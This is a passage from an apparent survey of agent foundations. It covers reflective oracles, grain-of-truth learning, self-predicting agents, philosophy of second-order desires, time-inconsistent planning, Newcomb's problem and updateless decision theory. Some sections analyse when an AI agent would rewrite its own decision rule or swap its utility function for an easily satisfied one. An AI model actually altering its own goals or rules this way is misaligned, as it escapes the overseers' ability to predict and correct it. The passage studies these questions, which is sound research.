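This proof doesn't show how to find the oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a search procedure that converges to one. At stage $k$, the procedure has a table of answers to the first $k$ queries, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps, checks for violations of the definition, and extends the table or backtracks. Each stage has finitely many tables to try, so the answers converge, but nobody can tell at any given time how close they are to their limits.

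A reflective oracle can't solve the halting problem. If it could, a program could use it to calculate what the search converges to, and so find the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a query about that program. The program could then always output the opposite of the likelier answer. The definition of a reflective oracle requires its answers to match the program's output, which would be impossible in this case.

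### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code. If the first is certain to show heads, the second will show tails, so the first should have shown tails. They can't both predict correctly, and if each tries to simulate the other, neither finishes.

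The agents that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano designed don't simulate anyone. Each has a model of the world, itself a program with access to the oracle, which shows what would happen if the agent's output were heads and what would happen if it were tails. From this model the agent writes a comparison program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$P(E=1)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+EU(\text{heads})-EU(\text{tails})\big)$$

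where utilities lie between 0 and 1. The agent never runs $E$. It makes the single query $(E,\tfrac12)$ and shows heads if the answer is 1 and tails if the answer is 0. This guarantees that it finishes and that it picks the better action whenever one is better.

Let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. Let $x$ be the probability that the first player shows heads, and $y$ the probability that the second does.

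1. For the first player, heads is worth $y$ and tails is worth $1-y$, so its comparison program outputs 1 with probability $y$.
2. For the second player, heads is worth $1-x$ and tails is worth $x$, so its comparison program outputs 1 with probability $1-x$.
3. If $y$ were above 0.5, the oracle would have to tell the first player to show heads, so $x$ would be 1. Then it would have to tell the second player to show tails, so $y$ would be 0.
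4. If $y$ were below 0.5, $x$ would be 0 and $y$ would be 1, which is also a contradiction.
5. So $y$ is 0.5. If $x$ were anything but 0.5, the second player would have a strictly better action and $y$ would be 0 or 1. So $x$ is 0.5 too.

Both players therefore show heads half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Classical game theory assumes that players can randomise. Here, the randomness comes from the oracle's answers, and each player treats the other as an ordinary part of the world.

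Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in every game with finitely many players and two actions each, the agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective about their comparison programs. The method extends to more actions by comparing them one pair at a time.

When a game has several equilibria, the agents' reasoning doesn't determine which one they play. Suppose two drivers want to keep to the same side of the road. By the same calculation, the oracle may lead both to keep left, both to keep right, or each to choose at random with equal odds. Agents that share an oracle therefore start with a common expectation whose origin the theory doesn't explain.

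Their world model also assumes that someone has marked where in the world the agent's output appears, because the model must show the effects of replacing that output. Given that mark, an agent like Emmy can work out the value of taking the five-dollar bill even when it is sure to take the ten. Evaluating actions this way is causal decision theory, under which two such agents defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma even if they are identical. The oracle removes the infinite regress, but it doesn't determine which decision rule to use.

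### Learning to predict an equal

The players above know each other's code from the start, but in 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who know only the game and learn about each other by playing it repeatedly. They proved that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. The grain of truth problem is to find a wide class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

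It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain a best response to any beliefs about which member the opponent is using. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class is the strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. But Leike and colleagues note that adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, puts the best response outside the class. Adding that best response changes what the opponent should believe, which changes the opponent's best response, and so on.

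Their solution is a class that is already closed under this process:

1. Fix a reflective oracle and take every strategy that a coin-tossing program with access to it can carry out. This includes all computable strategies, since a program doesn't have to query the oracle.
2. The oracle completes the probabilities of programs that might stall, so each program gives a proper probability to every move, and other programs can look these probabilities up.
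3. A program with the oracle can therefore compute a mixture that covers the whole class, as AIXI's mixture covers its hypotheses. This mixture belongs to the class.
4. Finding the best response to the mixture takes only comparison queries like those in matching pennies, so the best response belongs to the class too.
5. A computable game with such players in it is again a program with access to the oracle, so each player's hypotheses include the world it is actually in.

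The game theorist John Nachbar had proved that no class of strategies can have all of a certain set of attractive properties. Roughly, one of these properties is that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randomising one might make. The oracle's class lacks this property because it contains a strategy that, on move $t$, queries the oracle for the $t$-th program's move and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list of programs, so each one eventually makes a move that the opposing strategy never would.

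Bayesian players can get stuck playing badly when they don't know the game. Leike and colleagues describe two who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds. The second always shows heads and wins one third, though it could win every round by showing tails, tails, heads. Each is nearly certain from the start that any departure from its routine would mean zero reward forever, so neither tries one. Both have a grain of truth, but they never gather the evidence that would correct them.

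A method called Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, follows the best strategy for it for a while and then draws again. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that if all the players do this, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of its best response approaches 1, even in an unknown game. This standard compares the agent's strategy only with the best one available from its current situation, so an agent whose experiments have ruined its prospects still meets the standard if nothing could now improve them.

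*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, 2025) corrects part of this record. It states that the 2016 paper, which concentrated on unknown games, did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The new proof constructs the class of strategies explicitly and shows that Bayesian players in a known repeated game come to play almost as they would in a near-equilibrium. It also drops the earlier paper's condition that every player must know the others are Bayesian.

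Wyeth and colleagues are less confident about the real world, because the players have to share one oracle. They find this hard to justify when the players are separate people or machines. They consider an oracle more reasonable when an agent uses it to model both itself and its environment.

### Predicting one's own actions

The simplest way to put AIXI inside its own world is to have a single Solomonoff mixture predict both the agent's actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter show that, without a reflective oracle, this can fail even in a world that just sends each of the agent's bits back to it. For some sequences of actions, the probability the mixture gives to the whole series of correct copies shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because the copying program keeps a fixed share of its prior. The action sequences that cause this failure are uncomputable, and it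 is unknown whether the agent would ever produce one. Rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities always sum to 1 solves the problem for deterministic worlds.

Kusum uses reflective oracles to solve the problem for random worlds too. The proof relies on the predictor's hypotheses being able to use the predictor itself. For example, a hypothesis can say that each even bit copies the bit before it, and that the odd bits follow whatever probabilities the predictor gives. This hypothesis and the predictor always agree about the odd bits, so only the even bits can distinguish them. If the hypothesis takes 50 bits to describe, counting fixed overheads, the predictor can give a correct copy a probability of one half or less at most 50 times, whatever the odd bits are. The odd bits can represent the agent's actions.

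An agent can also replace planning with predictions of its own behaviour. Self-AIXI, proposed by Elliot Catt and colleagues in 2023, looks one step ahead and values each action by using a self-model to predict what it will do afterwards. The self-model learns from the agent's past choices, and can learn that the agent tends to choose well. The convergence argument requires Self-AIXI's actual policy to be among the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues assumed this, and Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class of policies for which it is true. The argument also requires another technical condition, which has not been proved for any class.

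Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues combine them. Their hypotheses are "universes", each of which gives probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. If $\lambda$ is a universe, $h$ the history so far and $\rho$ the mixture of all universes, then considering an action $a$ changes the weights:

$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

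Suppose an agent is about to play a prisoner's dilemma with a similar agent and considers two universes equally likely. In the first, each agent independently cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the second, with probability 0.1. Before choosing, the agent gives its opponent a 0.5 chance of cooperating. If it supposes that it will cooperate, the probability of the first universe rises to 0.9, and the opponent's chance of cooperating rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it supposes that it will defect, the opponent's chance of cooperating falls to 0.18. Each agent gets 3 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The expected score is then 0.82 × 3 = 2.46 for cooperating and 0.18 × 5 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.72 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. A causal reasoner would leave the opponent's chance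 of cooperating at 0.5, expect 1.5 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting, and defect.

Emmy got 0/0 because the formula divides by $\rho(a\mid h)$, which was zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the mixture to give every action a positive probability after every history, so the agent can never be completely certain what it will do. They argue that most sufficiently broad mixtures meet this condition anyway.

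They also prove that an agent whose prior favours simple universes always expects some similarity between itself and its environment, because two similar agents take less space to describe than two different ones. They prove only that the connection is positive, and it may be too weak to change a decision. To let universes contain agents that use the same predictor, they extend reflective oracles and introduce an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which they prove exists. Agents whose hypotheses include the true universe converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'.

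### From self-prediction to self-modification

These results concern agents that predict themselves and one another. The grain of truth theorems assume that the agent's original policy chooses every action to the end of the game, and Kusum's theorems cover only prediction. Self-AIXI comes closer to covering self-modification. It evaluates an action by predicting how it will behave afterwards, so it could in principle learn that a certain edit leads to careless play, as the realistic value function requires. But it would need evidence about such edits, and its convergence theorem doesn't cover an agent whose policy changes.

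The agents in matching pennies could treat building a successor as one of their actions, since their world model can include any program that uses the oracle. The Löbian obstacle wouldn't arise. In the register example, the agent could ask the oracle whether the successor writes a wrong pair with probability above one in a million. But the agent would then be trusting the successor by predicting its behavior, which the Vingean principle rules out. An agent with unlimited computing power and the oracle can already find the best policy, so a successor couldn't reason any better. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as the main limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle, and say it is "not clear how it treats recursive self-improvement".

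An agent can still be wrong to trust its later self, as the button case shows. Suppose the agent waits whenever the oracle reports at least a 90 per cent chance that it will press the button on some later day. The oracle is asked about a program that simulates the agent day by day and outputs 1 when it sees a press. If the agent never presses, the program never finishes, so the oracle may report that a press is certain. The agent then waits every day, and every answer it receives is consistent with the definition of a reflective oracle. With a deadline, the program always finishes, so the oracle can't report a press that never comes.

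Orseau and Ring's framework, in which the environment runs the agent's code, covers every kind of self-modification. Wyeth and Hutter accept that it seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little about the agent.

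## Whether a rational agent can choose to replace its desires or its decision rule

An agent that can predict its later self must still decide whether it approves of that self. The realistic chess agent approves of whatever serves its present goal, because expected utility theory gives it no other standard. People often seem to have another standard. They wish they enjoyed exercise or cared less about money, and some of them try to change.

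### Wanting to want

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argues that the capacity to have desires about one's own desires separates persons from other creatures with desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or lack some other desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug to understand them, but doesn't want to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

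Suppose two addicts crave a drug, also want to refrain, and always give in. One wants to act on the desire to refrain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on. A wanton can still be clever about getting the drug. The agent in expected utility theory could be a wanton, since the theory requires only that its preferences be coherent.

But a person can also ask whether they want their second-order desires, and so on. Frankfurt accepts that this series has no theoretical limit, but thinks a person can end it by committing decisively to one desire, which settles all the higher questions at once. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, replies that second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so adding them to a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". Someone could be a wanton about their second-order volitions too. If a decisive commitment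 ends the series, the commitment explains why one desire is more truly the person's own, and the ranking of desires into orders explains very little.

Watson distinguishes instead between what moves people and what they value. Their values are the principles and ends that they would defend, when calm, as making up a good life. People can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of others that they keep, and rejecting all of them at once would leave them with no standpoint. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) similarly distinguishes dispositions from commitments in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. Someone may be disposed to become addicted to social media without being committed to doing so, because a commitment includes a readiness to criticise oneself for falling short.

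Watson's account explains why the chess agent has so little basis for evaluating its own goal. An agent with only a single utility function ranks everything by that function and has no second set of values from which to criticise it. To evaluate its goal in Watson's sense, the agent would need values that can differ from whatever currently drives its choices.

### Preferences as part of the outcome

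In 1974 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested that decision theory could represent preferences about one's own preferences without being extended. In his version of the theory, people have preferences among propositions. "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is itself a proposition, so a smoker can rank it below "I prefer abstaining to smoking".

Suppose a smoker with a craving values smoking at 4 and abstaining at 1, but would value abstaining without the craving at 8. If the smoker can only smoke or abstain, they should smoke, since 4 is more than 1. If somebody offers a treatment that removes the craving but reduces the value of the outcome by 2, the smoker should accept it, since 8 − 2 = 6 is more than 4. The smoker's second-order preference to be rid of the craving affects what they should do only when some available action would change the craving.

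This works because the smoker's utility depends partly on the craving. Everitt and colleagues' goal-preservation theorem assumes that an agent's utility never depends on its modifications in this way. Under ordinary decision theory, it can therefore be rational for an agent to change its desires, but only if it already cares which desires it has.

Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, develops a formal model in which people value the act of choosing as well as its result. Choosing option $x$ from a menu $A$ has the value

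$$V(x,A)=v(x)-v(r(A))$$

where $v$ measures how good each option is by the person's ideals and $r(A)$ is an option on the menu that serves as the standard of comparison. Suppose a recovering alcoholic gives coffee a value of 3 and beer a value of 1. If the standard is the best option on the menu, choosing coffee over beer scores 0 and choosing beer over coffee scores −2. Having only beer available also scores 0, because the person gives up nothing better. Someone like this can only lose by having a choice, as Ulysses could with the sirens. If the standard is the worst option, choosing coffee over beer scores 2, and the person has a reason to keep the beer on the menu. Ji defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as though one had it, so the model evaluates choices and doesn't settle whether to edit one's desires.

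### Acquiring a desire because it is useful

An agent may also have a reason to change its desires when it doesn't care about them for their own sake. People usually want something because it is good, because it resembles things they already want, or because it leads to those things. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh 1992) adds that wanting something may be useful even if getting it isn't.

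In MacIntosh's example, a nuclear power that wants to minimise harm faces the same problem as the agent with the thief. It can deter an attack only by being ready to retaliate, but retaliating would just kill more people. The philosopher David Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition to retaliate, it is also rational to act on it, even though the act serves none of the agent's preferences. MacIntosh thinks that every rational choice must serve the preferences the agent has at the time. He therefore recommends replacing the preference, so that retaliating serves what the agent wants if an attack comes.

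One objection is that the agent acquired the new preference only as a means of deterrence, so it should drop the preference once deterrence has failed. MacIntosh answers that the agent had an instrumental reason to acquire the preference, but the preference is for retaliation as an end. After the attack, nothing the agent wants gives it a reason to change back.

The exact preference the agent adopts therefore matters. Suppose it learns after the attack that the enemy's decision was already irreversible, so no threat could have prevented it. An agent that simply wants to retaliate will still do so, for no benefit by its original standard. MacIntosh recommends a narrower preference, to retaliate only against attackers whom a readiness to retaliate might have deterred. But he judges each choice by the agent's preferences at the time and does not evaluate the sequence as a whole. If the deterrent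 fails, the agent causes the harm it once wanted to prevent and has no reason to regret it.

### Choosing for a self with different values

In MacIntosh's account, an agent uses its present preferences to choose which preferences to have next. The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can always do this. In Paul's 2014 work on transformative experience, a person deciding whether to have a child doesn't know what being a parent will be like, so they can't assign utilities by imagining the outcome. Becoming a parent may also change what they care about, which makes it unclear whether their present values or their values as a parent should count.

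Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that such a person should combine the values of their different selves, much as a group combines the values of its members. Suppose someone now values remaining childless at 6 and having a child at 4, but as a parent would value having a child at 9. If they remain childless, their values stay the same. If they give their present self weight $w$ and their later self weight $1-w$, having a child is worth $4w+9(1-w)$, which exceeds 6 when $w$ is less than 0.6.

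This method weakens goal preservation in the chess agent. Keeping its old utility function is worth 6, while replacing it with a constant 1 is worth 1.5 by the old function and 10 by the new one. The agent therefore makes the swap if it gives the new function more than about 53 per cent of the weight. An agent that gives its successors' utilities a large weight can improve its score by creating successors whose utility functions are easy to satisfy. The calculation also assumes that the two selves measure utility on the same scale, which is as hard to justify as it is for two different people. Pettigrew's approach lets an agent take a successor's values into account, but the result depends on weights that expected utility theory doesn't supply.

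### The inconsistent planner

Preferences can also change just because time passes. In the mid-1950s the economist Robert Strotz studied people who choose the plan they currently prefer most, then prefer something else as the time to act approaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes experiments on how people and other animals discount delayed rewards. These suggest that preferences shift because a small, early reward can become more attractive than a larger, later one as the early one gets close.

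A simple formula produces this pattern by dividing each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose a planner faces this decision tree:

- On day 0, the planner can lock in a payment of 90 dollars on day 12, or keep the choice open.
- If the choice is still open on day 10, the planner can take 60 dollars at once or wait for 100 dollars on day 12.

| Path | Value on day 0 | Value on day 10 |
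|---|---|---|
| Take 60 dollars on day 10 | 60/11 ≈ 5.5 | 60/1 = 60 |
| Wait for 100 dollars on day 12 | 100/13 ≈ 7.7 | 100/3 ≈ 33.3 |
| Lock in 90 dollars for day 12 | 90/13 ≈ 6.9 | 90/3 = 30 |

A naive planner intends to wait for the 90 dollars but keeps the choice open, and on day 10 it takes the 60. A sophisticated planner predicts that it would take the 60 dollars if the choice stayed open. It compares the present value of that outcome, 5.5, with that of the 90 dollars, 6.9, and locks in the 90. Strotz recommended binding oneself where possible and otherwise choosing the best plan that one will actually follow.

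Discounting by a constant factor avoids the problem. At 0.9 per day, 100 dollars due in two days is worth 81 dollars on day 10. On day 0 both rewards are worth less by the same proportion, so on both days the planner prefers to wait. Strotz showed that if discounting depends only on the length of the delay, only a constant factor guarantees this consistency.

A self-modifying planner could edit its discounting instead of giving up 10 dollars to bind itself. On day 0, it wants its later selves to keep using its day-0 weights (1/11 for day 10, 1/13 for day 12 and so on), not to adopt a constant discount factor. The edited planner would be consistent from then on, but its preferences would always depend on the date it happened to edit itself.

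### Sticking to a plan

The best path on day 0 is to keep the choice open and then wait, which costs nothing and is worth 7.7. Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice allows a rational agent to do this by following through on the plan it originally judged best. But on day 10 the planner prefers the 60 dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone can choose against their overall preferences without the choice showing that their preferences were different. If the planner cares about keeping to plans, the utilities should already include this, and waiting is then simply the option with the highest utility.

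Michael Bratman offers a reason to wait that doesn't depend on disliking broken plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people can pursue complicated goals only because their plans settle some questions in advance, so rationality favours keeping to a plan unless there is a problem with it. He thinks rationality also requires planners to consider how they will see the matter when the plan is over. On day 12, the planner would regret having taken the 60 dollars. Bratman has since suggested that in such cases there may be rational pressure to change the present preference. This suggestion is closer to MacIntosh's view than to the view that the planner should act against that preference.

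Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are essential. Someone who browses the web while writing a memo has to stop in time to finish, but doesn't have to stop at any particular second. On their view, a rational person only has to pass up what is best at the moment often enough to finish the memo, whether or not they planned when to do so. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes the puzzle these views try to solve, which is that people seem to do better by their own standards if they resist temptation without spending resources to commit themselves in advance.

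The case for resolute choice is stronger when the agent's tastes never change. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and the agent holds one at random. Tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing. If the agent learns that it has one of the first 34, it can take either 2,400 dollars for certain or a gamble that pays 2,500 dollars unless its ticket is number 1, in which case it gets nothing. Before the draw, this is a choice between a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 dollars and a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, and many people prefer the second, so they plan to gamble. Someone who especially likes certainty may abandon that plan and take the sure 2,400 dollars after learning that they hold one of the first 34 tickets.

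An expected utility maximiser can't reverse itself in this way. Before the draw, it compares $0.34\,U(2400)$ with $0.33\,U(2500)$, taking the utility of nothing as 0. After the draw, it compares $U(2400)$ with $\tfrac{33}{34}U(2500)$, which are the same two numbers divided by 0.34. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Hammond generalised this point in the 1970s and 1980s. Among agents that plan by working backwards, only those that maximise expected utility and update by conditionalization can always carry out the plan that looks best at the start.

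McClennen and others who allow agents a special preference for certainty reject the assumption that agents must work backwards. Rabinowicz's *Between Sophistication and Resolution* (2020) defends an intermediate policy, wise choice, which doesn't require agents to evaluate a later decision in isolation from what came before it.

Hammond's result suggests that an expected utility maximiser with stable goals has no need to bind itself or change its decision rule. But the result concerns decision trees in which the agent's plan affects the world only through the actions it takes. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle violates this condition. A billionaire will pay a million dollars tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. By the afternoon, the billionaire has either paid or not, so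 nobody has a reason to drink. Anyone who foresees this will find it hard to form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that someone who was right to adopt the plan to drink the toxin should carry it out, which many philosophers find absurd.

### Newcomb's problem

In the best-known case of this kind, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by Robert Nozick in 1969, a reliable predictor responds to the choice itself. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday the predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make, and the agent values each dollar equally.

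Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given the act:

$$V(A)=\sum_o P(o\mid A)\,U(o)$$

Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so the expected value of doing so is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars. Taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the expected value of that choice is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 dollars. An evidential agent therefore takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were right only 51 per cent of the time.

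Causal decision theory divides the possibilities into states $k$ that the agent can't influence, and gives them the same probabilities whichever act it is considering:

$$V_c(A)=\sum_k P(k)\,U(A,k)$$

In Newcomb's problem, the relevant states are a full opaque box and an empty one. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the box is full. Taking only the opaque box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ dollars, and taking both boxes is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000$. Taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever $p$ is, so a causal agent takes both.

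Evidential theorists can point out that people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Causal theorists such as Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis answered that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people. Somebody who took both boxes and found the opaque one empty couldn't have won a million by choosing differently, because that box was already empty when they chose.

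Causal theorists also use medical cases. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence that one has the gene, so the evidential formula seems to advise against it, although abstaining does not prevent cancer. Some evidential theorists reply that smokers who notice their own liking for cigarettes already have this evidence, so smoking gives them no more. But this reply assumes that agents know a good deal about their own motives.

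### Why a causal agent would pay to change

Now suppose a causal agent learns about the game on Monday and can rewrite itself on Tuesday. The predictor will examine the agent on Wednesday, and the agent will face the boxes on Thursday.

1. If it stays as it is, it will take both boxes on Thursday. The predictor will probably foresee this, so its expected winnings are 11,000 dollars.
2. If it becomes an agent that takes one box, the predictor will examine the new code on Wednesday and will probably put the million in the box. Its expected winnings are 990,000 dollars.
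3. The edit causes this difference, because it happens before the prediction and determines what the predictor finds.
4. The causal agent should therefore pay any price below 979,000 dollars for the edit.

The agent's goal does not change. It wants money on both Tuesday and Thursday, but its new rule leads it to turn down 1,000 dollars.

If the predictor had examined the agent on Monday instead, Tuesday's edit could not affect the contents of the box, and the causal agent would have no reason to give up the extra 1,000 dollars. A causal agent preparing for many such games would rewrite itself to take one box when the prediction comes after the edit and both boxes when it came before. The date of the edit permanently affects its behaviour, as it did for the planner with inconsistent discounting. The new rule isn't evidential decision theory either, since the agent would still smoke in the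 medical case.

Evidential agents can want to replace their decision rule too. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the 1,000 dollars behind. Once an evidential agent sees the million, its choice gives it no further evidence about what the box contains, so it would take both. A good predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty. Before the prediction is made, the agent would therefore pay to become one that leaves the 1,000 dollars. Demski and colleagues observe that agents of both kinds may also want to be able to make credible threats, since neither theory advises carrying out a failed threat when doing so would leave the agent worse off.

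### Does a rule refute itself by recommending another?

Causal decision theory recommends its own replacement, but this shows that the theory is mistaken only if a correct theory of rational choice never recommends becoming an agent that violates it.

Derek Parfit's 1984 example of an armed robbery challenges this premise. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all anyway, to stop them from identifying his car. He therefore takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and he reels about, telling the robber that he loves his children and asking him to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive. Taking the drug is rational on almost any theory. The man's actions under its influence are still irrational, and a theory that implies both is no worse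 for it.

Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it tells people to believe some other theory instead. He argues that this doesn't show the theory is false, because a belief can be useful without being true. He also describes a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats won't work on him. This example counts against Gauthier, who would have to accept that the man's ravings are rational because they express a disposition that it was rational to acquire.

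Without some restriction, the premise would refute every decision rule. Suppose a tyrant will destroy a city unless an agent starts choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Any rule that gives weight to the city's survival will recommend the change, but nobody thinks this shows that alphabetical choice is rational.

Yudkowsky's case for self-endorsement excludes the tyrant by considering only fair problems. As Demski and colleagues explain it, a problem is fair if an agent's success depends on its choices and not on other features, such as its programming language or the way it reaches its decisions. The tyrant's problem is unfair because the tyrant punishes a way of thinking. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition because the predictor rewards anyone who would take one box, for whatever reason. Yudkowsky concludes that a rule is flawed if it recommends its own replacement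 even in fair problems. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent would pay up to 979,000 dollars for a disposition that it would already have if it followed a better rule.

The restriction also weakens Parfit's example. The robber leaves because he can see that threats won't get the safe open. If he could see an agent's decision rule just as clearly, an agent that refused to give in to threats would be protected without taking a drug or becoming irrational.

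Causal theorists can accept this definition of fairness and still reject the conclusion. The edit on Tuesday causes a million dollars to appear, while leaving the second box on Thursday causes a loss of $1,000. These are different acts with different effects, so a causal theorist can consistently recommend the first and advise against the second. James Joyce, another defender of the causal theory, argues that people who take one box are richer on average because the predictor gave them a better pair of boxes. Given the same boxes, a person who takes both always gets $1,000 more than a person who takes one.

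This reply succeeds against the simple inference. Self-endorsement also isn't enough to make a rule correct, because an agent that values keeping its present rule above everything else will endorse that rule however bad the resulting choices are. Yudkowsky can treat the causal agent's wish to change its rule as a refutation of causal decision theory only if he assumes that a theory of rational choice should identify the best rule to have, as well as the best act in each situation. Causal theorists reject that assumption when judging what someone facing the two boxes in Newcomb's problem should do.

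The objection to causal decision theory is harder to reject when designing an agent that can edit itself. A causal agent that can change its decision rule will soon stop following causal decision theory in many situations, so the theory will no longer describe its behaviour, even if it correctly described the choice to change. If the agent adopts a new rule on Tuesday, its designers need to analyse that rule to predict what it will do on Thursday. If the predictor examined the agent on Monday, before the change, the new rule will still leave it with an expected 11,000 dollars. Yudkowsky counts this as a failure of the original rule, whereas a causal theorist thinks the agent did the best it could with boxes it could not change.

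## Conditions under which an updateless agent has no reason to modify itself

Causal and evidential agents can both want to change their decision rule before a predictor examines them. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 as a rule that removes this motive. At every point, an updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations, so it should gain nothing by committing in advance. Demski and colleagues offered a proof of this in 2025 and knew of no earlier published one, but their theorems need assumptions that would be hard for a real agent to meet.

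### Paying when the coin lands heads

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, also from 2009, shows what UDT demands. Omega, which can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so and nothing if not. The agent knows all of this. Before the toss, its two policies have these values:

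$$\text{pay on heads: }\tfrac12(-10)+\tfrac12(100)=45\qquad\text{refuse on heads: }0$$

If the coin lands heads, paying costs $10 and gains nothing, so a causal or evidential agent refuses. Before the toss, however, the same agent would have paid any sum below $45 to become an agent that hands over the $10. An updateless agent does hand it over, because it still assigns a probability of one half to each side of the coin. Demski and colleagues compare this to a utilitarian who maximises the total welfare of the agent's possible selves.

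Someone who has just seen heads may not care about a self who would have seen tails. One way to reconcile UDT with the older theories is to say that it identifies the best policy while they identify the best act. Abram Demski rejects this compromise in *Coherent Care*. He argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice should not set those decisions against one another. An agent that refuses to pay on heads saves one possible self $10 and costs another $100. This is a strong reason to design an agent that pays, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the purpose changes once the coin has landed.

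UDT also works against the thief who can foresee whether the agent would retaliate. An updateless agent deters this thief by adopting a policy of retaliating, and doesn't first have to modify itself to want revenge.

### Choosing one response or a whole policy

Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, picks a response to one observation at a time:

$$\pi^*(o)=\underset{a\in A_o}{\arg\max}\;\mathbb{E}_p\big[u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\big]$$

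Here $o$ is the observation, $A_o$ is the set of actions available after observing $o$, and $\pi^*$ is the agent's own policy. The condition $\pi^*(o)=a$ means "I do $a$ when I observe $o$". The expectation uses the prior $p$, the probabilities the agent had before observing anything.

Dai noticed that this version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again after being told that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each. Let $q$ be its prior probability that it presses red on the other occasion, and suppose it treats the two choices as independent. The expected value of red is then $5q$ and that of green is $10(1-q)$, so it presses red whenever $q$ is above two thirds. If $q$ is 0.9, red is worth $4.50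 and green $1, so the agent presses red both times, as it thought likely, and gets $5 instead of $10.

An agent in this position has a reason to modify itself. If it could press green the first time and also rewire itself to press green the second time, it would expect $10 instead of $4.50.

In 2010 Dai corrected the fault by having the agent choose its whole policy at once:

$$\pi^*=\underset{\pi\in\Pi}{\arg\max}\;\mathbb{E}_p\big[u\mid\pi^*=\pi\big]$$

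$\Pi$ is the set of all policies. This version, UDT 1.1, compares pressing green both times, which is worth $10, pressing red both times, which is worth $5, and the two mixtures, which are worth nothing. It presses green both times. UDT 1.0 would do the same if nobody told it which occasion it was on, because a single response would then determine both choices.

### Trust as having no wish to interfere

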